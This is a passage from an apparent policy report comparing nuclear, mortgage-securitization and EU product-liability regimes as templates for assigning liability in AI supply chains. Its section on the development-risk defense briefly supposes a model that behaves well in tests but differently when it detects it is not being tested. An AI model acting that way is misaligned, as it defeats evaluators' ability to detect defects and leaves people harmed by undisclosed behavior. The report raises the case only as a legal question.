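India was debating its first nuclear liability law in June 2010, when the Bhopal verdict imposed no penalty on the American parent company. The law that passed that August made the operator strictly liable up to 15 billion rupees. But under Section 17(b), an operator that had paid victims could recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment or substandard service had caused the accident. This right applied even if the contract did not mention it, as Mondaq notes.

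Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* describes foreign suppliers' liability under India's 2010 law as "open ended" and a key reason for their reluctance to enter the Indian market. That overstates their liability under Section 17(b), because an operator could recover from suppliers no more than it had paid in compensation, at most 15 billion rupees (about $170 million today). Suppliers had better reason to fear another section, which preserved victims' rights to sue under other laws. India and the United States announced an insurance pool in 2015 to reassure suppliers. According to CSIS's *Back in Play*, the pool failed largely because companies worried about the cost of insurance and their remaining liability.

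No American or French company built a reactor in India under the 2010 law, although Russia continued to supply reactors. The law was probably one reason, but the high price of Western reactors, local opposition and the 2017 bankruptcy of the American supplier Westinghouse also delayed projects.

In December 2025, India's parliament passed the SHANTI Act to replace the 2010 law. Operators will be able to recover money from suppliers only if a contract expressly says so or somebody intended to cause the damage. The South First points out that the governing BJP helped defend Section 17(b) in 2010, when it was in opposition. The Wire criticizes the new act for barring civil courts from matters assigned to the government's claims bodies.

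The operator's limit doubles to 30 billion rupees (about $340 million), but only for reactors with more than 3,600 megawatts of thermal power, according to a table published by Mondaq. Westinghouse's AP1000, which India has long discussed buying, produces about 3,400, so its operator's limit would still be 15 billion. For reactors of 1,500 megawatts or less, the new limits are lower than the old one. The government covers damage above the operator's limit, up to a total of 300 million special drawing rights, an international reserve unit (a little over $400 million). It can raise this ceiling, but unless it does, victims of an Indian nuclear disaster would have a smaller guaranteed fund than the $470 million Bhopal settlement of 1989, even before adjusting for inflation.

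| Regime | Limit on the operator's liability | Operator's right to recover from suppliers | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $16.3 billion, shared among reactor owners | Little use, because the same insurance covers suppliers | Congress decides |
| Paris Convention, as revised | At least €700 million | By contract only | More public money in some countries |
| Japan | None | By contract or for intentional harm | The state helps if the operator cannot pay |
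| India, 2010 law | 15 billion rupees | By contract, for defective supplies or for intentional harm | Government, up to a ceiling |
| India, 2025 act | 1 billion to 30 billion rupees, depending on size | By contract or for intentional harm | Government, up to a ceiling |

### Whether protecting suppliers costs safety

Rathore (2026) argues in *Shared Liability* that India's old law gave suppliers a financial reason to make safer equipment and that the new act removes it. The argument is sound in principle, because a designer that will never pay for an accident saves money by leaving out a safety feature, unless its customer or a regulator insists on it.

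A cap on liability weakens an operator's reason to pay for better equipment, as Shavell's argument about limited assets implies, so the operator may not insist on it as firmly as is usually assumed. In the United States, the insurer of the reactor that fails covers the first $500 million of damages, and the reactor's owner makes the same $158 million payment per reactor as every other owner. The owner may therefore pay close to nothing in extra damages for having caused the accident.

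American owners have other reasons to be careful. An accident can destroy a plant worth billions of dollars, and the NRC inspects plants and can shut them down. The shared payments also give every owner a reason to worry about safety at the others' plants. Months after Three Mile Island, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*. Teubner worried that group liability weakens each member's own care, but here it also seems to have encouraged the members to police one another.

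A legislature could protect suppliers from lawsuits and still make them contribute to compensation. The United States belongs to an international compensation fund, and a 2007 law requires American nuclear suppliers to pay the country's share. Nearly two decades later, the Energy Department was still working out how much each supplier should pay, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Nuclear law is a strong counterexample to the claim that nobody can attribute a danger with many makers, because legislators attributed it to the operator in one sentence. It is weaker evidence against Beck's claim that such dangers are beyond insurance, since the private policy on an American plant would cover 0.6 percent of a $90 billion loss.

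### An operator, a site and a pool for AI

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) is among the papers that propose borrowing parts of this system for AI. A legislature would first have to decide who counts as the operator. A nuclear operator runs the machine where the accident happens, so its closest counterpart in AI is the deployer, while the developer resembles the firm that designed the reactor. Copying the nuclear rules exactly would therefore make the seller in the waterworks case solely liable and protect the much richer developer.

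Holding the developer liable instead would compensate the victims, but it would excuse the fine-tuner and the seller, who were mostly at fault, unless the developer kept a right of recourse against them like the one in India's 2010 law. A developer that hosts its own model resembles an operator in some ways, but once it publishes the weights, anyone with a copy becomes an operator.

Reactor owners must also get a license before they start, and the government uses this requirement to make them buy insurance. Neither the EU nor the United States requires a license to train or release an AI model. Kierans and colleagues suggest using a liability cap to attract developers to a certification scheme, and cite Price-Anderson as a precedent for voluntary adoption, although American law makes the insurance compulsory for large reactors.

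The NRC can list every place where an American reactor might fail. There are 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). Governments could also list the data centers big enough to train the largest models, but a model, unlike a reactor or a polluted site, can do harm anywhere someone uses it.

New reactor designs are also making nuclear sites harder to count. Orrick's *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026) explains that regulators have always assumed large, one-off plants, but companies plan to build microreactors in factories and deploy them in fleets. Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts of electric capacity do not contribute to the shared payments. As of early 2025, they needed at most $74 million of insurance, and the government would cover further damage up to a total of $560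 million. The public therefore takes on more of the risk as reactors get smaller and more numerous, and AI models are far easier to copy than reactors.

An AI pool would have fewer members who could pay. American reactor owners could provide $15 billion before the surcharge. Raising that much from 28 equal members, the number the supply-chain map suggests for models, would cost each member about $540 million, well above OpenAI's reported cover for new AI risks. Google could afford that, but most fine-tuners could not. A flaw common to several models might also leave many members facing claims of their own when they had to contribute to the pool. Nuclear pools have a milder version of this problem. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors for a time, so the operators lost income just as they had to contribute to TEPCO's rescue.

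Mutual inspection would also be harder among AI developers. Most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they could show one another their mistakes without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their training methods, and few would let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model.

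## Mortgage finance: selling the risk on, and what the three industries share

Nuclear law fixes liability on the firm that runs the reactor, and the firm can't sell that liability. In American mortgage finance before 2008, by contrast, a firm that made a risky home loan could sell it within weeks, and the buyer could sell it again. By April 2010, one in four American homeowners owed more than the home was worth, and households had lost almost $7 trillion in home value, according to opening remarks at a hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010).

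### How a loan changed hands

Securitization means pooling loans and selling investors the right to the borrowers' payments. For subprime loans, which went to people with weak credit records, a mortgage broker usually found the borrower and earned a commission when the loan closed. The commission was often bigger if the borrower accepted a higher interest rate than necessary. The broker had dealt with the borrower and was well placed to know whether the income on the loan application was real. Brokers typically promised lenders that applications were accurate, but many were tiny firms that could not have covered the loss from a false one.

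Lenders funded the loans, often on a few weeks' credit from a bank, and made their profit by selling them. They could have checked borrowers' incomes, but many offered loans that required no proof of income. At Washington Mutual, high-risk loans rose from 19 percent of new lending in 2003 to 55 percent in 2006, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Goldman, Ratings Agencies and Others Blasted in Senate Report for "Crappy" MBS*.

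On paper, the lender carried the heaviest responsibility in the chain. It warranted that each loan met stated standards and agreed to buy back any that did not, along with loans that defaulted in the first few months. This promise depended on the lender's ability to pay. When defaults rose in late 2006, buyers returned bad loans all at once, and lenders with little money of their own could not buy them back. New Century, one of the largest lenders, went bankrupt in April 2007.

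An investment bank bought thousands of these loans, put them in a trust and sold securities backed by the payments. It divided the securities into slices called tranches. Holders of the top slice were paid first, and holders of the bottom slice took the first losses in return for more interest. The bank earned fees for this, and it could find out how sound the loans were because it hired outside firms to check samples. The largest of those firms, Clayton Holdings, found that 28 percent of the loans it reviewed between January 2006 and June 2007 fell short of the required standards. Its clients accepted 39 percent of the failing loans anyway. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission criticized banks for disregarding their own checks and not informing investors.

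Rating agencies told investors how safe each slice was. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities from 2000 to 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. The bank selling the securities paid for the rating and could hire a different agency. The agencies generally did not check individual loans, and regulators found in 2008 that none of the agencies they examined had comprehensive written procedures for rating such securities, as HousingWire's *SEC Takes Rating Agencies to Task* reported. The agencies also promised almost nothing, disclaiming their ratings as mere opinions, according to a 2011 Senate investigation, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

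Banks then pooled the riskier slices of many deals into new securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to much of the result. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the agencies thought that if one slice failed, a second was very unlikely to fail at the same time. Suppose two slices each have a 5 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25 percent. If the same fall in house prices would make both fail, the chance is 5 percent, or 20 times as high. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

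Pension funds, insurers and other investors earned somewhat more interest on mortgage-backed securities than on other top-rated securities. They saw the rating and summary data but not the loan files. The trust that held the loans had the right to make lenders buy back bad ones, but investors usually needed 25 percent of a deal's voting rights to force its trustee to act.

Some buyers also paid the insurance company AIG to cover their losses, through contracts called credit default swaps. AIG collected small premiums and set aside very little against $79 billion of exposure to mortgage securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that AIG's senior managers did not understand the terms of these contracts. The federal government eventually committed $182 billion to keep AIG in business.

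*Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) identifies seven points in this chain where one party knew more than another and this caused problems. Almost every party had a contractual promise from the firm before it in the chain, but those promises all depended on house prices, so they failed together.

### The test at a credit score of 620

About two-thirds of American mortgage lending already ended up in securities in 1993. Later growth came in subprime, where the share of loans that lenders sold rose from under 30 percent in 1995 to over 80 percent in 2006. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) tested whether selling loans made lenders careless.

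Keys and colleagues used a cutoff in FICO scores, which American lenders use to sum up a borrower's credit record and which nearly always fall between 500 and 800. They argued that investors in subprime securities treated 620 as a rough minimum. A loan to a borrower with a score of 621 was therefore much easier to sell than a loan to one with 619, although the two were almost equally likely to repay. If lenders had checked both with the same care, borrowers with 621 should have defaulted slightly less often.

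The sample covered more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little or no proof of income, about twice as many had credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The two groups had similar interest rates and down payments, but the loans just above 620 were 10 to 25 percent more likely to default than those just below. Only about 5 percent of such loans defaulted within two years, so the difference was roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

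Keys and colleagues found no such gap among borrowers who fully documented their income, for whom the cutoff was 600. This fits their explanation that a lender's effort matters most for facts a credit score leaves out, such as whether the borrower's job is secure, and that a lender about to sell the loan has little reason to look for those facts.

A second test came from a Georgia law that, from October 2002, made later holders of a predatory loan liable for it, with no limit on punitive damages. Rating agencies became reluctant to rate pools that included Georgia loans, demand for them collapsed, and the legislature weakened the law within months. Keys and colleagues report that the jump at 620 shrank while this law and a similar one in New Jersey were in full force, and returned afterward.

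Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, accept that defaults jump at a credit score of 620 but explain the jump differently. In 1995 Freddie Mac, one of two government-sponsored companies that dominate the American mortgage market, told lenders to examine applicants below 620 with particular care. Fannie Mae, the other, issued similar guidance, and both built the cutoff into software that most lenders used. On this account, lenders checked an applicant scoring 619 more thoroughly than one scoring 621 because the guidelines required it, whether or not they planned to sell the loan.

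The two theories differ on whether selling became easier at 620. Keys and colleagues' main data contained only loans that lenders had sold, so it could not show what share they kept. Bubb and Kaufman used data on both sold and kept loans, and found that the number of loans and the default rate jumped at 620 but the share sold did not. The cutoff also remained in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for these securities had closed. The laws in Georgia and New Jersey restricted risky lending directly, so they could have changed defaults without affecting sales.

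Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets, one for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and one for loans sold to private firms. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets overlapped, because 18 percent of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) then added data on loans that banks had kept and still found that securitization affected the screening of subprime loans with little documentation.

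Bubb and Kaufman have the better argument about the cutoff, since a test of what selling does must first show that selling changed there. But they have shown only that the 620 cutoff is a bad test, and selling may still have done harm. Rajan, Seru and Vig, in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, provide evidence that does not depend on the cutoff. They found that as securitization grew, interest rates depended increasingly on credit scores and other easily recorded facts. A statistical model fitted to earlier loans then predicted too few defaults, particularly among borrowers with little documentation.

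If Bubb and Kaufman are right, the mortgage case also offers some hope for long supply chains, because two large buyers changed how lenders across the country checked applicants by issuing guidelines, providing software and threatening to stop buying their loans.

### Who answered for the crisis

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to explain the financial crisis. In January 2011, a majority of its members concluded that the crisis was avoidable and came from "human action and inaction". They blamed the Federal Reserve above all, because it alone had the power to set prudent lending standards and had not done so. They also blamed banks, rating agencies, regulators and a "systemic breakdown in accountability and ethics". Citigroup's chief executive had told the commission that a $40 billion position in highly rated mortgage securities would not have caught his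 attention.

Rusch notes in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* that four of the ten members dissented. Three of them put more weight on a worldwide credit boom, and the fourth blamed government housing policy. The majority blamed so many parties that its account resembles Beck's farmland, where everyone is a cause and nobody is held accountable. But the Commission referred some cases to the Justice Department. In 2016 Senator Elizabeth Warren counted nine individuals among those referrals and reported that prosecutors had not charged any of them.

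Companies paid a great deal. These are some of the largest settlements with the federal government over mortgage securities, several of which included states and other agencies:

| Company | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | November 2013 | $13 billion |
| Citigroup | July 2014 | $7 billion |
| Bank of America | August 2014 | $16.65 billion |
| Standard & Poor's (rating agency) | February 2015 | $1.375 billion |
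| Goldman Sachs | April 2016 | $5.06 billion |
| Deutsche Bank | January 2017 | $7.2 billion |
| UBS | August 2023 | $1.435 billion |

The totals overstate what the companies paid in cash. Bank of America's figure, for example, included $7 billion of help for borrowers, such as reducing what they owed. Much of the misconduct had taken place at Countrywide, Merrill Lynch, Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, which Bank of America and JPMorgan had bought during the crisis. The purchases gave the government solvent companies to pursue, but the buyers' shareholders paid for loans that other firms' managers had approved.

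Claims under the contractual promises brought in much less. In 2011 Bank of America agreed to pay $8.5 billion to settle buyback claims on Countrywide securities originally worth about $424 billion, or about 2 cents per dollar of original value. In 2015 New York's highest court ruled that the six-year limit for such claims began when the lender made its promise, not when the investor discovered that it was false. A year later, a federal appeals court threw out a $1.27 billion penalty against Bank of America over loans that Countrywide had sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The judges held that knowingly breaking a contract is not fraud unless the seller meant to deceive when it made the promise.

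Hardly any senior bankers went to prison. Kareem Serageldin of Credit Suisse received 30 months in 2013 for hiding losses on mortgage securities. Lee Farkas, who ran a large mortgage lender, received 30 years for a fraud that included selling fake loans. A jury acquitted two Bear Stearns fund managers in 2009, which probably discouraged prosecutors. Angelo Mozilo, Countrywide's former chief executive, settled a civil case for $67.5 million, part of which the company paid. After the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, by contrast, more than 800 bank officials went to jail.

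Justice Department officials mostly blamed the difficulty of proving intent. A banker could point to the rating, the lawyers' approval and the disclosures in the prospectus, and the buyers were professionals. Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate in 2013 that some banks were so large that charges might damage the economy, which made them hard to prosecute, though he later qualified this. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, doubted both explanations. He argued in 2014 that the law allows deliberate ignorance to be treated as knowledge, and that prosecutors had grown used to settling with companies instead of building cases against individuals.

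The evidence from Citigroup supports Rakoff. Richard Bowen, a Citigroup executive, told the Commission that he began warning his superiors in 2006 that most of the mortgages in one large program were defective, although the bank was promising buyers that the loans met its standards. *How FCIC Spurned Its One Chance at Greatness* (Black, 2015), a column by a former bank regulator, criticizes the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission for failing to act on such evidence. Black assumes more criminal intent than a jury might have found. Still, Bowen's warnings show that someone in the chain knew about the defects, so divided knowledge cannot explain the whole failure.

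### Curran on who gained

According to LSE's *Book Review* (2017), *Risk, Power and Inequality in the 21st Century* by the sociologist Dean Curran uses the 2008 crisis, among other cases, to show how class shapes who suffers from modern dangers, whereas Beck tended to stress that they reach rich and poor alike. Curran also sees organized irresponsibility as a way to make money. People can profit from actions that are fairly harmless on their own and avoid blame because the damage arises only when many such actions combine. Owners and highly paid staff in finance gained most from this.

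The pay records partly support Curran. Lucian Bebchuk and two colleagues at Harvard calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers took out about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, before both firms collapsed. But the same executives also kept shares that lost enormous sums, which suggests they didn't know disaster was coming. Curran's argument doesn't require them to have known, since someone can benefit from a system without understanding its dangers.

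### Keeping 5 percent of the risk

Congress responded in 2010 by requiring firms that securitize loans to keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk. The rule has applied to home mortgages since December 2015, and it restricts selling or hedging the retained part.

The effect on a firm's incentives depends on which 5 percent it keeps. Suppose $300 of extra checking would cut the chance of default on a $200,000 loan by 1 percentage point, and a default costs $80,000. The checking saves $800 on average, so a lender that keeps the whole loan will pay for it. A firm that keeps 5 percent of every slice saves only $40, so it will not. A firm that keeps the bottom slice takes the first losses, so it saves close to the full $800 as long as total losses stay within that slice. The American rule allows either method, or a mixture.

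The exemptions are wide. Regulators first proposed to exempt only very safe home loans, with a 20 percent down payment required for purchases. After lenders and housing groups objected, the final rule of 2014 exempted any "qualified mortgage", a category that limits risky features but sets no minimum down payment. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's guarantees also count in place of the 5 percent while the two are under federal control. In 2018 an appeals court exempted the managers of certain corporate loan funds, because the loans are bought on the open market and the managers never own them.

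Most home mortgages are exempt from the rule, so the best evidence comes from loans on offices, shops and other commercial property. The economist Craig Furfine found in 2020 that commercial mortgages became safer after the rule took effect, with smaller loans relative to the property's value and more income to cover the payments, though interest rates were also higher. This suggests that the rule works where it applies, but it would not have prevented the 2008 crisis by itself. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and Lehman Brothers kept far more mortgage risk than any 5 percent rule would have required and lost heavily because they misjudged it.

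### Britain's named senior managers

Britain tried to hold individuals accountable instead. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that top bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed, in 2016 for some firms and 2019 for others (*Client Briefing Note Phase 1 SMCR Changes*, 2026). Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally wanted managers to have to prove they had taken such steps, but the government dropped this reversed burden of proof before it took effect.

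Enforcement has been rare. Figures that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) released to a consultancy showed 34 investigations of senior managers in the regime's first years, of which 11 had ended without action and one had led to a fine. Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, received that fine of £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Regulators could have punished this personal misconduct without a map of who was responsible for what.

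A smaller case is more relevant to supply chains. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. TSB had relied on a sister company, which in turn relied on dozens of subcontractors. In 2023 regulators fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because it was his job to make sure that the sister company was ready, and he had not done so.

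The small number of fines could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that managers have little to fear. In a 2020 evaluation by the regulator responsible for banks' financial safety, about 95 percent of surveyed firms said the regime had a positive effect on behavior. This is only modest evidence, because firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work.

The government is now lightening the regime to reduce costs. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) describes the first phase, which includes changes to criminal record checks, temporary appointments and responsibility maps, and mostly took effect on April 24, 2026. The second phase requires Parliament to amend the main financial services statute, according to CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* (2026). HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior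 Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes to shorten regulators' deadline for deciding on a new manager from three months to two, which the FCA already meets for 94.7 percent of applications. These changes mostly affect paperwork and approvals, and leave a named person responsible for each area.

### How an AI chain compares

A mortgage lender could sell a loan and have little more to do with the borrower, whereas an AI developer that hosts its own model keeps control of it. Few investors knew which broker had arranged a loan, but a business usually knows whose model it is using, so the developer could lose customers everywhere after a notorious failure. This risk to its reputation remains even if it publishes the model's weights.

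Reputation is weaker protection than it sounds. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had depended almost entirely on their reputations for decades, yet they still gave top ratings to securities that collapsed. Reputation restrains a firm only if customers can detect poor work before it does damage. Competitors were also ready to take business from any agency that was too strict.

AI suppliers also promise less in their contracts than mortgage lenders did. Lenders warranted the quality of every loan and agreed to buy back bad ones, while the big AI suppliers limit most claims to a year's fees. A fine-tuner with a flawed model usually has no comparable buyback promise to enforce.

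Mortgage finance and the AI supply chain both depend on measurements that are easy to pass from seller to buyer. Investors bought loans based on credit scores, and lenders stopped collecting information the scores left out. A company choosing an AI model can compare benchmark results much more easily than it can find out how each model handles a broken sensor. If benchmarks determine sales, developers have less reason to test for anything else. Products built on the same model can also fail together, much as mortgages in different states did when house prices fell nationwide.

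Georgia's experience is a warning for legislators who want to extend liability along the chain. When the state made later holders liable for bad loans, the market reacted at once. Buyers left, and the state gave in. A state that did the same to companies using AI might face a similar boycott, though a national law would be harder to avoid.

### The three records side by side

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Mortgage finance |
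|---|---|---|---|
| Liability without proof of fault | Superfund imposes it for cleanup but not for illness; no court applied it to Union Carbide | Yes, for the operator, with a gap in American law for lesser accidents | Only for broken promises about loans; deceived investors generally had to prove more |
| Control of the risk | Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary ran the plant; the parent influenced its design | The operator runs the reactor; the designer does not answer to victims | Lenders controlled the checks, but many had failed by the time claims arrived |
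| Ability to pay | The subsidiary could not; the parent could | Up to about $16.3 billion in the United States; Japan's operator needed state support | Large banks could; many lenders could not, and AIG needed a rescue |
| Duty to produce evidence | Union Carbide's toxicity studies surfaced too late; Superfund lets the government demand records | Regulators have access; victims may have little access to the designer's records | Government subpoenas worked; investors struggled to see loan files |
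| Escape by contract or company structure | Subsidiaries protect parents; contracts do not defeat Superfund claims | The law protects suppliers; the operator cannot escape | Lenders sold the loans, and time limits ended many buyback claims |

The five questions come from the ways these industries left victims uncompensated or firms unpunished. Fukushima's evacuees began receiving money within weeks because they did not have to prove carelessness, whereas the US government was still settling with banks 15 years after the mortgage crash. This contrast is the reason for the question about fault. People who lost their jobs in the recession had no claim against anyone, so a rule that does not require proof of fault also has to cover the right victims.

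Compensating victims is different from preventing harm, so who controlled the risk is a separate question from who paid. Japan's reactor operator paid compensation, but no court examined whether the reactor's American design had contributed to the harm. Bank of America's shareholders paid for Countrywide's loans after the people who approved those loans had left.

The question about money comes from Bhopal and New Century, because in both cases the firm closest to the danger owed more than it had. The question about evidence comes from Union Carbide's unpublished studies. DuPont's neighbors in West Virginia did much better than the Bhopal victims, partly because they had an independent science panel.

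Finally, a firm that passes the other four tests can still escape by moving the liability elsewhere. Chemours took over DuPont's chemical liabilities along with the business, and mortgage lenders sold their risk every few weeks. Superfund shows that a legislature can partly prevent this.

None of the three industries passes all five tests. Nuclear power comes closest, and legislators chose its main failures, which are protecting the designer and limiting compensation. Three industries, all of which had disasters, are too few to prove that the list of tests is complete. The list also leaves out regulation before an accident, which the Commission thought could have stopped the mortgage crisis without any lawsuits.

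## Product liability law in the European Union

Under a 1985 European directive, people injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the question by including software in its definition of a product. It replaces the 1985 directive for products first sold or put to use in the EU after December 8, 2026. No court has applied it yet, so its effect on AI is still open to interpretation.

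European Union law counts software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. It does not count information as a product, so a publisher is not liable under these rules if an e-book gives the wrong dose of a medicine. Developers will probably argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. The argument is much weaker when a model controls a machine, because nobody reads the output before it does harm.

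Models already on sale stay under the old rules. However, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a later substantial modification or update may bring a product under the new ones.

### Which firms are liable

A manufacturer is anyone who makes a product, has it made, or puts their own name on it. Manufacturers are liable for the whole product, including defective components that they built in or allowed others to add. The maker of a defective component is also liable. Components include "related services", which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. Internet access is not a related service. A compute provider would probably argue that it sells an ordinary service, which the directive does not cover.

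Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer too. Where safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's purpose, performance or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. This could cover the fine-tuner in the waterworks case, even though the fine-tuning falls far below the AI Act's computing threshold.

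A developer that can still update its model after selling it remains liable, as the manufacturer, for defects that its software or a missing safety update causes later. Modifications it has authorized also count as within its control, so it may find it hard to blame a customer for fine-tuning done on the developer's own servers.

When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the importer and any authorized representative are also liable. A European subsidiary that supplies an American developer's model might count as an importer. A distributor is liable only if no responsible firm in the EU can be found and the distributor fails, within a month of a victim's request, to name one or its own supplier. The directive's preamble applies the same rule to online platforms, but only those that lead an average consumer to think the platform or a trader it controls provides the product.

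### A drug pump that misreads a comma

Suppose an American developer trains a general-purpose model, mostly on English text. A small German firm fine-tunes it to calculate doses of a blood thinner, and a Dutch manufacturer builds the result into a hospital infusion pump. The model occasionally ignores the comma in "7,5", which is how many Europeans write 7.5, and the pump delivers 75 milligrams. Dozens of patients bleed to death and hundreds suffer lasting injuries, with total losses of €100 million.

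| Possible defendant | Why it may be liable | Its best defense |
|---|---|---|
| Pump manufacturer | It made the finished product | Nobody could have discovered the defect |
| Fine-tuner | It supplied a defective component or substantially modified one | The flaw was in a part of the model it did not change, or came from the pump's design |
| Developer | It supplied a defective component | The flaw came from the pump's design or the fine-tuning |
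| Developer's EU importer or representative | The developer is outside the EU | Much the same as the developer's |
| Hospital | Only under national law, usually for carelessness | It used the pump properly |

The patients must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. A warning cannot by itself make an unsafe product safe. A developer whose terms forbid medical uses could still be liable if it should have expected them, although its stated purpose for the model would count in its favor.

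Several presumptions make it easier for the patients to prove their case. A court must presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, if it failed to meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if the defendant fails to disclose evidence it was required to produce. Once the patients establish a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typical of the defect. A pump that delivers a tenfold overdose has obviously malfunctioned, and bleeding is the typical result of too much blood thinner. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, for example by showing that a patient was bleeding before the pump was connected.

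Suing the developer is harder, because the overdose shows that the pump was defective but not which firm's component caused the defect. The patients can ask the court to order the developer to disclose its test results if their claim is plausible and the request is proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees them. If the evidence is still too complex, the patients need only show that the model was probably defective, or that a defect probably caused the damage. The Council of the European Union lists machine learning among the technologies that can create such difficulty, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI works.

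This largely answers Beck's complaint that victims lose because they cannot prove causation. It also resembles Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction rule, except that the victim does not have to prove carelessness. But the directive's disclosure rules cover only the two sides in a lawsuit, and leave evidence held by third parties to national law. Patients who sue only the pump manufacturer may never see the developer's tests, so they have good reason to sue all three firms.

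Until the AI Act's postponed duties for medical devices take effect in August 2028, the presumption about safety rules is less useful than it looks, because the patients would have to rely mainly on the older safety rules for those devices.

### Who ends up paying for the pump

The firms are jointly and severally liable. Suppose the patients' losses total €100 million, the pump manufacturer has €70 million, the fine-tuner has €3 million and the developer could pay the whole loss. If the patients win only against the manufacturer, they can collect at most €70 million, but they can collect the full amount if they also win against the developer.

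The firms then divide the loss under national law and their own contracts. In a smaller accident, the manufacturer might pay patients €20 million. It could recover none of this from the fine-tuner if the fine-tuner was a small enterprise, with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in sales or assets, and the manufacturer had waived its right of recourse. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) notes that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. Germany considered its existing contract law sufficient.

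The developer may also owe the manufacturer very little. The directive voids only limits on liability to the injured person, so a contract can still cap what one firm recovers from another, unless national law treats the cap as unfair. If the manufacturer pays the developer €1 million a year and the cap is one year's fees, the manufacturer bears at least €19 million, even if the flaw was entirely in the original model.

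### Unknowable defects and open-source models

A company escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the company itself knew. This defense would not cover the decimal comma error, because a simple test would have exposed it. A developer would have a better argument if its model behaved well in tests but differently when it detected that it was not being tested. The European Union intends manufacturers to remain liable when they design products that can develop unexpected behavior, and courts will have to decide how to reconcile this with the defense. A developer that still controls its model may also have to take account of what researchers learn after the sale.

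Member states can depart from this defense. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland plans to continue excluding it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model is therefore not liable, but a company that builds that model into a pump is liable for its defects. Charging for software makes the supply commercial, and so does taking personal data in return, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its other products. The directive covers products that businesses supply free of charge, which suggests that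 giving the weights away will not be enough to qualify.

### Which countries are ready

The directive does not apply directly, so each country must write it into national law by December 9. By Reed Smith's count, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by about August. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, and the law was published on October 27. As of December 4, Austria had finished consulting on a draft but had no government bill before parliament.

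A victim in a country that misses the deadline generally can't enforce a directive against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to sue the state for being late.

National versions also differ on disclosure of evidence. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, while the Finnish draft rules out using fines or bailiffs to enforce disclosure. Finnish claimants would depend on the presumption of defect to make a company cooperate.

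### When the victims are businesses or public bodies

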